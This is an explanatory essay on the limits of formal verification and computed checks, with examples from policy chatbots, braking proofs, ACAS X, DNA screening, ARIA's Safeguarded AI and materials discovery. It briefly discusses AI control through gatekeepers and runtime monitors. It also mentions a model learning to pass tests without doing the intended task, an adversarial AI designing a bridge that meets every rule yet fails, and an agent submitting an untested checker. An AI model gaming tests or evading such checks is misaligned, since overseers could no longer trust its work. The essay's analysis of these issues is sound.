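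Suppose a policy gives paid parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months of service. An employee who has worked there for 14 months, four days a week, asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot says yes. If the translation records her as full-time, the solver will correctly conclude that the answer follows. But the employee never said she was full-time, and the policy may not specify whether four days a week counts as full-time. A better translation would leave her full-time status unspecified, and the solver would then report that the answer depends on it.

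Two translations can therefore go wrong. The administrator can review the policy carefully before anyone uses it, but nobody reviews the translation of each answer as it arrives. Amazon's researchers describe making several translations and comparing them, which should catch many random mistakes but won't catch one that all the translations share.

When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is Amazon's own best-case figure. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a checker. If 1% of a chatbot's answers break the policy, a checker that accepts every answer is 99% accurate but misses every violation. Amazon's researchers have separately reported that their method very rarely declares an invalid answer valid. That claim is more useful, but it also comes from the company that sells the service.

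Independent evidence about the translation step is less encouraging, though it doesn't cover Amazon's product. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to read the instructions for a task and write a program that accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones. The 222 tasks included customer service, app use and software repairs. In a common setup, the models' programs rejected 79 to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

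In one banking task, a program written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. The agent's own test solution had omitted the same look-up, and the agent submitted the program without ever seeing it accept a valid solution.

Amazon's customers can review the translated policy, and checking an answer against a few rules is easier than writing a general program, so the service may do much better than this. I would still want a company to test it on its own policy before relying on it, by giving it answers that staff know are wrong and measuring how many get through.

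### Open texture in law

A company can rewrite a vague policy, but a court has to apply the law as it stands, even to situations that legislators may not have foreseen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used the term "open texture" for the way rules written in general words have both clear and doubtful cases. Legislators can't remove all the doubt in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts or decide what they would want in each.

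Formalising a rule does not remove its open texture. A programmer can write "if x is a vehicle, x may not enter", and a solver will apply the rule correctly once someone has said whether x is a vehicle. The programmer could list bicycles as vehicles and roller skates as exempt, but a delivery robot might be on neither list. Whoever classifies the robot is making a legal decision, and the solver's proof takes that decision as an assumption.

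People who encode tax and benefits law reply that much of it consists of calculations, thresholds and exceptions that a computer can handle well. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala for this work, in which lawyers and programmers collaborate and put each piece of code next to the legal text it implements. When they encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. In their approach, people decide the doubtful classifications and enter them as facts, and the program computes what follows.

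One of their examples is an American tax rule about selling a home. A single person who has owned a house and used it as a principal residence for at least two of the previous five years can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from tax. If the profit is $300,000, a program can calculate that $50,000 is taxable, and it can apply the rule's many exceptions more reliably than a tired official. But if the seller divided the year between two houses, someone has to decide which was the principal residence. Under the regulations, that depends on the time spent in each and on factors such as where the person works, votes and receives mail. If they decide it was the house that wasn't sold, the whole $300,000 may be taxable. The program will calculate the taxable amount reliably from either decision, whether or not the decision is right.

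I find this reply convincing for rules like this one, because most people who sell a home have only one and nobody disputes the classification. It is much weaker for a rule that requires "reasonable care", because applying that rule consists almost entirely of deciding whether the facts fit the words. People disagree about how much other consequential work resembles the tax calculation.

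## What does a proof about a plan guarantee when it rests on a model of the world?

A proof about a plan guarantees that the plan is acceptable provided that the model of the world behind it holds, so the proof is a certificate relative to a model. The model is needed because a plan is a series of actions, such as braking or adding a chemical, but people care about its effects. As with the water utility's dosing controller, proving anything about those effects takes a world model, which describes how the world responds to each action. Engineers have used such certificates to find and fix real faults, but the proof doesn't show that the model is right.

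### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of certificate a general form with three parts. The world model predicts what may happen after an action in a given state of the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails.

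The world model can express two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers who know that a sensor fails once in 10,000 readings can put that probability into the model. If they don't know how likely ice is, they can include both icy and dry roads without assigning probabilities, and the plan must then be safe on both.

In the simplest case, the result is a statement of this form:

A → [α]S

The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains. A stands for the starting conditions, S for the specification, and α for everything the plan and the world may do according to the model. The formula means that if A is true at the start, S is true after every possible run of α. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, has a core of under 2,000 lines, but it also relies on outside software for arithmetic.

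However good the prover is, α is still a description that somebody wrote. Platzer imagines taking a verified model of a bouncing ball and renaming the file "car". The proof would still work, but it would not make any car safer.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is one reason to verify a plan only for a limited period of operation, then stop or switch to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. But ε has to be estimated from experience with the model, which may be very limited in a new situation.

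### A braking example

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The vehicle takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate b. It covers a distance of v·t during the delay and v²/(2b) while braking, so it stops in time if the gap d satisfies:

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration b of 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 + 33.3 metres, or about 43 metres, to stop. On ice, b might be only 2 m/s², and the vehicle would need 10 + 100 = 110 metres.

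If the vehicle keeps a gap of 43.3 metres, its developers can prove that it never hits the obstacle, assuming that its braking deceleration b is at least 6 m/s². On ice, where b is lower, the vehicle still has 33.3 metres left when it starts braking, but it hits the obstacle at about 59 km/h. The proof remains valid because it only applies to cases in which b is at least 6, so a checker could run it again after the crash and still accept it.

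For more complicated machines there may be no neat formula for the stopping distance, and nobody can simulate every possible run. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 to deal with this. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state x of the system a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
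- dB/dt ≤ 0 along every motion that the model allows, so B never rises.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so it cannot become positive and the system cannot reach an unsafe state. Finding a suitable function can be hard, but checking one only requires confirming three inequalities.

For the vehicle, once its brakes have taken hold, a suitable function is the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has left:

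B = v²/(2b) − d

B starts at or below zero if the vehicle has enough room. If the vehicle has run into the obstacle, d is negative and B is positive. That leaves the third condition. Suppose the vehicle actually slows at a rate a, which may differ from the b that its developers assumed. Its speed then falls at rate a and the gap shrinks at rate v, so:

dB/dt = v(1 − a/b)

dB/dt is zero or negative as long as the vehicle brakes at least as hard as the developers assumed. If they assumed a deceleration of b = 6 but the vehicle reaches only a = 2 on ice, dB/dt is 2v/3, so B rises and the certificate no longer applies.

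### Models that allow too much

The developers could account for ice without predicting exactly how hard the vehicle will brake, by letting b take any value from 2 to 8 m/s². As long as the real value always lies in that range, the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that can't. A plan that is safe for every behaviour in the model is then also safe in reality.

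But the vehicle now needs a 110-metre gap even on a dry road, which would make it almost useless in city traffic. If the developers also allow for complete brake failure, b can be zero and no gap is large enough, so the verifier can only approve staying parked. A model loose enough to be safe may therefore leave the verifier with no useful plan to approve. Developers can often tighten a model by measuring more. A vehicle that can detect ice could keep a gap of 110 metres on ice and 43 metres on dry road, but the guarantee would then also depend on its ice sensor.

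### ACAS X

ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows how these trade-offs work in practice. It warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them how fast to climb or descend. It chooses the advice using a very large table of scores, which a computer has optimised to prevent collisions while minimising alarms. The specification requires that no other aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

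Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table indirectly. For each kind of advice, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid the other aircraft, and used a theorem prover to prove that the region is safe. They then compared the table with these regions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem for the simplest of these models: if the aircraft start in a safe region and the system only issues advice that the safe regions permit, they never collide.

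The proof assumes that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice promptly and firmly enough. Pilots do not always follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew received opposite instructions from an older system, TCAS, and an air traffic controller, and obeyed the controller.

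Jeannin and colleagues checked 648,591,384,375 points in a development version of the table. Assuming that the pilot took three seconds to react, they found about 15 billion points (2.3%) where the table's advice fell outside the safe region although other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% included points where none of the available advice met the safety conditions, for example because the aircraft were already too close.

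In one counterexample, a pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an aircraft that was 1,200 feet higher and descending just as fast. The two would have passed each other's altitude well before they met. The table advised the pilot not to climb, and obeying would have brought the two aircraft dangerously close about 20 seconds later. The team traced the fault mainly to the table's poor timing estimates, which the developers started to improve.

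*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a follow-up by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), shows how much such results depend on the model. The original model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, but ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. When the team allowed for a second piece of advice, the number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was likely to react. ACAS X could therefore probably still have resolved most of the original counterexamples.

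Some of the remaining flagged cases may also be false alarms, because the safe regions are conservative. The team calls the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the points in the ACAS X table, and ACAS X interpolates between them.

Later research has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the other pilot as an independent player who may make the worst possible move. The model still has to limit how sharply the other aircraft can climb or dive, because no strategy guarantees escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

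Proofs of this kind are also becoming easier to produce. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took people hundreds of hours, and presents a way to generate an explicit description of the safe region automatically. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to decide what to assume pilots and aircraft might do.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

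A proof about software that never controls a machine also relies on a model of the software's surroundings. For a database spread over several computers, the proof rests on assumptions about the network, the disks and the operating system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems of this kind whose developers had verified their main parts.

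Of the 16 bugs found, eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One system assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but the real network could, and the duplicates made the stored data inconsistent. In another system, a tool could approve an incorrect program if the prover crashed.

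The team found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented the kind of bug they were meant to prevent. Three research prototypes are a small sample, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but the location of the bugs suggests where to test. The team built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

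### Checking the model while the plan runs

A safety proof is useful only while its assumptions hold, and a machine can check some of them as it runs. ModelPlex, a method that Platzer developed with Stefan Mitsch, derives these checks from the verified model. It works out which changes the model allows from one moment to the next and produces a monitor that checks the machine's readings against them. As long as the readings pass, the safety proof applies to the real machine as well as to the model.

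Platzer's ball model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so the monitor would report a violation at the first bounce if its readings were reasonably accurate. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of what is happening.

Even an immediate warning can come too late. If the vehicle brakes on ice 43 metres from an obstacle, a monitor will soon detect that it is slowing at 2 m/s² instead of 6, but by then the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The monitor would have to detect the ice earlier, for example from a light touch of the brakes, while the vehicle could still increase its gap.

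The simplex design, from the 1990s, is built around this need to act early. A complex controller, which could be an AI system, runs the machine most of the time. A small decision module switches to a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

Suppose the AI system proposes accelerating from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The vehicle would travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and the backup controller would then need 44.1 metres to stop it, including the distance travelled during the half-second delay. The decision module therefore allows the acceleration only if the gap is at least 46.1 metres. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.

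This design requires no proof about the AI system, which is a major advantage because the system's behaviour may be too complicated to analyse. But the calculation still assumes b = 6 m/s², so a proof about the backup controller is no more reliable on ice than the original proof. ModelPlex monitors can serve a similar purpose and also check whether the world behaves as the model allows.

A backup also needs a safe state to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a stop. A water utility can go back to its old corrosion inhibitor, but some plans have no safe state to fall back on. A central bank, for example, can't take back an announcement that investors have already acted on.

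### Plans that people respond to

People may change their behaviour because of a plan, whereas ice forms regardless of whether a vehicle's developers assumed a dry road. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an automated vehicle might drive a million miles without an accident and then become less safe as other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A vehicle that always leaves a gap of 110 metres would probably have a similar problem, because other drivers would keep pulling into the gap.

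In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government bases a policy on it, because people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In some periods, higher inflation has gone with lower unemployment, possibly because firms mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products and hired more workers. If a government deliberately keeps inflation high, firms and workers come to expect it, and the extra jobs may disappear. A proof that the policy will keep unemployment below 4% could be valid in a model of the old data, yet unemployment could still rise above 4%.

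*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in machine learning, where a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a navigation app predicts how long a side road will take. The road takes 10 minutes when empty, and every 100 drivers add half a minute. If the app predicts p minutes, 4,000 − 100p drivers choose the road, and nobody does once p reaches 40.

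The app first predicts 10 minutes, which was correct before it started sending drivers to the road. Now 3,000 drivers use it, and the journey takes 25 minutes. If the developers update the prediction to 25, only 1,500 drivers come and the journey takes 17.5 minutes. After more updates, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, which matches the actual journey time.

On a narrower road, where every 100 drivers add 1.5 minutes, a prediction of 10 minutes leads to a 55-minute journey. When the app then predicts 55 minutes, nobody takes the road and the journey takes 10 minutes again. The prediction keeps swinging between 10 and 55 minutes, although a prediction of 28 would have been correct.

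Perdomo and colleagues prove that a repeatedly updated prediction settles if people respond weakly enough to it. How weak the response has to be depends on how the developers measure errors. Even then, the prediction may not lead to the best outcome. It can be accurate while the side road is still more crowded than anyone would want.

A planner can try to include people's responses in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. For the wider road, the planner could allow for all 4,000 drivers choosing it at once and prove that the journey will never take more than 30 minutes. That guarantee doesn't depend on predicting anyone's choice, but it doesn't help a planner who needs to keep the journey under 15 minutes. The guarantee also assumes that the app won't attract drivers from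 elsewhere.

The planner could run a trial instead, but a small one may mislead. If the app sends only 50 drivers down the wider road, they add 15 seconds to the journey, so the original prediction of 10 minutes looks almost perfect.

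## How much consequential work could be recast into checkable forms?

Recasting a task means changing what an AI system has to deliver so that a trusted checker can confirm something useful about the result. Suppose a railway asks an AI system for a new timetable after a storm. Nobody can predict how long the search will take, but if engineers stop it after ten seconds and switch to a simple fallback, they can prove that the railway will have a timetable in time. A small program can also check that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at once. Neither the proof nor the check shows that the timetable suits the passengers. Researchers disagree about how much important work could be recast in this way, and neither side has estimated the share.

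### Designing systems so that people can verify them

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious case for recasting. They argue that people should build powerful AI systems to provably satisfy human requirements, and that AI itself will soon make the proofs feasible. They also want to require proofs for physical equipment, so that drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety.

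Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design programs that are easy to verify. A loop that counts down from 100 obviously stops, while nobody knows whether a search for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture would. A dosing controller can be written using only countdown loops. This answers the standard objection that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. That limit has the same cause as the unsolvability of the halting problem, and it applies to a checker that has to give the right verdict on every program. A checker that requires a proof can reject the difficult ones.

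Omohundro thinks a system that can't supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. But in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), one commenter predicted that this rule would be cripplingly uncompetitive if it covered every potentially dangerous use of AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, also expects a lot of work to remain outside the reach of proofs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he doubts that conventional software will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks of the unverified systems.

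He also points out that verification tools can't prove anything useful about even a small model, because a few billion parameters are far too many. Supporters largely agree, and they mainly propose to check what the model produces, such as a program or a control policy, and leave the model unverified. His objection therefore only affects plans to prove things about the AI system itself.

### Do engineers know enough about the world?

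Critics have a stronger objection to proofs about physical effects. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules that a theorem prover could work from. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would need data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's cells, which are often missing. In 2024 researchers at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

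Omohundro uses bridges as an example. Engineers design bridges with equations, tables of material properties and design rules instead of simulating every atom, and they know roughly when each of these tools applies. Bridges built this way rarely fall. If engineers wrote the rules in Lean, an AI system could deliver each design with a proof that it follows them, and a buyer wouldn't have to take an expert's word that it does.

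But design rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make it collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still fails. This is a serious problem, because people need certificates most when they don't trust the producer. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack in a specified class, but an attacker may find one that the specification leaves out. Proof that a design follows the rules would be much more useful against honest mistakes.

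Supporters also reply that an inexact model can still be useful, as with the over-approximations described in the previous section. They think the approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. They concede that it works poorly for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for outcomes that depend on what particular individuals do.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates assume closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He also says that run-time monitoring, which he likes, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second complaint seems unfair, because the monitor checks the model that the guarantee depends on.

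The first complaint is harder to answer. Supporters say that verified power grids, networks and other infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, and that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up. This position is coherent, but it falls far short of a general method for controlling AI. For example, even if a grid's control software were proven secure against break-ins, a chatbot could still persuade an operator to switch off the power.

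### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous sequences

DNA synthesis is a good test of these arguments because both sides use it as an example. A synthesiser makes DNA from a file that lists the sequence of bases. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound for any sequence a customer orders.

A much simpler requirement is that the order matches no sequence on a list of known dangers. Engineers could define a match as any run of 50 letters that appears in both the order and a listed sequence. An order of 3,000 letters contains 2,951 such runs, and a program can look them up almost instantly. The engineers could also prove that the control software never starts the machine unless the order has passed this check.

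A buyer or regulator would still need to know that the machine in the laboratory runs the software described in the proof. Supporters suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Critics expect people would also have to keep inspecting the machines, which would make the certificate less portable than a mathematical proof.

Even if all of this works, a sequence that matches nothing on the list could still cause harm. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have several three-letter spellings in DNA. If each of 100 amino acids had two, more than 10³⁰ different sequences would produce the same protein. A screening program can handle this by translating the DNA into amino acids before comparing it, but a list still can't include a danger that nobody has discovered. Screening can also block harmless work, such as vaccine research that needs fragments of listed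 viruses. Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar difficulty when he challenges supporters to specify safety for a biology laboratory without blocking legitimate biosecurity research.

To prove that a genetic sequence cannot cause harm, engineers would need a model of what it might do in a living body. Critics argue that predicting this precisely would require simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

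Supporters answer that a safety proof needs far less than a full simulation. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so they propose checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. With, say, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus would not be infectious. Supporters admit that this test is beyond current capabilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells.

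The critics seem to have asked for more precision than a safety proof requires. But the supporters' test would establish only that a virus cannot infect people, and DNA can do harm in other ways, such as by giving bacteria the instructions for a toxin. The claim that two proteins don't interact is also a claim about chemistry, so the method that predicts it would need laboratory evidence.

Omohundro's more modest proposal is for an authorised body to review sequences and cryptographically sign the safe ones. The synthesiser would refuse anything unsigned, and engineers could prove that it does. This would be a large improvement on a machine that makes whatever its owner requests. However, as with software, a signature shows only who approved the sequence.

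### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro list fourteen projects that could advance their approach, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. A lock is much simpler than a cell. Omohundro suggests how to design one so that it can be verified. In ordinary locks, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. A better design would keep the checking part out of reach, so that nothing a picker can touch reveals the correct shape.

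Hatfield-Dodds considered the lock a neat test of the whole approach and offered to bet against it. A co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, with full access to the design. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

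The participants soon had trouble specifying what counted as picking the lock. One asked whether a custom-built device that opened it in some surprising way would qualify. Another replied that any definition would have gaps nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. They left disputes to an arbiter.

Ignoring a draw, the supporter breaks even at these stakes if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. He later put his chances below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but he did not concede. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he had claimed that such projects should happen, not that they will. If the first deadline passes without a lock, that will be stronger evidence of how few people have tried than of whether a provably unpickable lock is possible. A lock that experts tried and failed to pick would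 be better evidence of what is possible, though only for locks.

### What happened to Britain's Safeguarded AI programme?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to settle some of these questions by funding the work. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would verify its outputs before anyone acted on them.

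In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a call for teams to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. David Dalrymple, who then ran it, said in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that he would probably have selected no team. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside, almost a third of the programme's budget, into tools for modelling and verification.

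ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or advises on physical processes. Projects from the first phase continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA says AI had advanced faster than it projected and disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The second phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. That demonstration presumably matters less if anyone can get a powerful model without the safeguards.

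In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) sets out the programme's new thesis, which starts with cybersecurity. Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had favoured software because the programme needed results sooner and feedback comes much faster in information technology. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The American programme HACMS had already shown that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers.

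None of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are infeasible. ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team could succeed or fail at it, and the reasons it gave were speed and the availability of powerful AI. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the change is some evidence that guarantees for physical systems take more time and effort, because when ARIA needed results quickly, it chose an area where engineers can describe most of the relevant system exactly, as the critics would have expected.

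Ammann also suggests that verification of scientific models in fields such as epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then confirm that an epidemic model uses the same infection rate throughout and always accounts for everyone in the population, but a model that passed could still predict far too few deaths.

### Will work drift towards what machines can check?

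In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. During training, a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. If a checker takes one second per attempt, a single computer can score 86,400 a day. If the only way to test a corrosion inhibitor is to leave it in a pipe for six months, a laboratory can run many pipes at once, but it can use the results to improve its next attempts only twice a year. On this view, AI will automate tasks that are easy to check first.

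Tasks whose outputs are easy to check tend to be automated sooner, but there are many exceptions, since models already write fluent essays and give plausible advice. The tendency also applies to checks that don't certify the output. A program's test suite is quick to run and useful for training, but a model can learn to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. Rapid automation of a task is therefore weak evidence that anyone can certify the results.

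Organisations may start to prefer work that machines can check. Suppose a biosecurity team spends 20 hours a week on screening software and 20 hours on unusual orders that the software can't classify, and AI cuts the software work to two hours. The team could use the 18 saved hours to examine unusual orders, where a mistake may matter most. But its managers may prefer more verified software, because they can count the proofs and show them to a regulator. The team would then build an impressive record of verified work without getting any better at judging new dangers.

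So far this is more a worry than a finding. Quick checks could also have the opposite effect by freeing people to work on harder questions. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For the biosecurity team, that would mean spending some of the 18 hours examining what the list of dangerous sequences leaves out.

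## What can computation establish about a designed molecule, material or machine?

A computed check shows what a model predicts about a design, so it is only as reliable as that model, which people have to test against measurements. When an AI system proposes a crystal, a protein or a machine part, a computer can estimate whether the crystal is stable, how the protein folds or how far the part bends under load. These estimates cost much less than laboratory tests, and researchers use them to discard most of the poor candidates.

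### Energy above the convex hull

The usual check for a proposed crystal compares its energy with that of everything else the same atoms could form. If a mixture of other substances has a lower energy, the crystal can in principle break down into that mixture. Researchers estimate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave in a material, and express them in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

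Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy and a known compound AB has an energy of −400 meV per atom. Four atoms in the proportions A₃B could form AB with two atoms of A left over, for an average of −200 meV per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B with an energy of −210 meV per atom is 10 meV per atom lower than this mixture, so it counts as stable. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies that any mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull. Stable compounds lie on the hull, and unstable ones lie above it.

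Suppose someone discovers A₂B, at −300 meV per atom. The proposed crystal, A₃B, could then break down into A₂B plus a spare atom of A, which together average −225 meV per atom. That puts A₃B 15 meV per atom above the hull, even though its own energy hasn't changed. A small program can check this arithmetic instantly, but it can't check that the list of competitors is complete, because nobody knows every compound the atoms could form.

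Lists of competing materials are often incomplete. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rechecked 894 materials that an earlier project had reported as stable. They removed duplicates, compounds already in a major database and some compounds that DFT handles badly, which left 603. Only 298 of these were still stable when the team compared them with a fuller set of competitors, including other materials from the same project.

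The energies can also be wrong. The most common version of DFT puts the nickel chloride NiCl₃ on the hull, while a more accurate version puts it 109 meV above. The only stable nickel chloride chemists have found is NiCl₂, which supports the second result. The first calculation was done correctly, but its approximation was poor for this compound. An and colleagues repeated the calculations with the better version and simulated whether the crystals would survive the vibration of their atoms, which left 109 candidates.

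Even an accurate calculation of this kind describes a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. Chemists make most inorganic crystals in furnaces, where similar elements often end up scattered at random over the same positions, which is called compositional disorder. Heat favours disorder because atoms have many more random arrangements than ordered ones. If two elements share a set of positions equally, the advantage of disorder is at most k·T·ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV, so an ordered arrangement whose energy is only a few meV lower is unlikely to survive.

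The hull also does not show how to make a compound. A stable compound may form too slowly to be practical, or its ingredients may evaporate first. Conversely, a material above the hull can last. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite, but it persists because its atoms cannot easily rearrange.

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, tested the hull as a filter by accepting every compound within 50 meV of it. About 53% of the accepted compounds had a record of synthesis, and the filter rejected about 20% of all the compounds with such a record. The share of accepted compounds that can be made may be higher than 53%, since some of the others may be possible to make but nobody has tried.

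Within a single family of crystals, the hull can be a good guide to whether a crystal will form. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes experiments on NASICON compounds, ion conductors that may be useful in batteries. The intended crystal type formed in 90% of trials for compositions on the hull, 37–40% for those up to 41 meV above it, and 21% for those higher than that, with none forming above about 62 meV.

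### What did A-Lab make?

In November 2023 a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, according to Chemistry World (2024). *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. The team chose targets on the hull or less than 10 meV above it. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other models identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. If a recipe failed, the system tried another.

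Robert Palgrave of University College London soon questioned the analysis, and in March 2024 he and others published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined all 43 products, including two that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds. The targets had similar elements in separate positions, whereas in the known compounds those elements share positions.

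X-rays can't always distinguish these two cases, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need to show both that the pattern matches the target well and that no known compound, or mixture of known compounds, explains it equally well.

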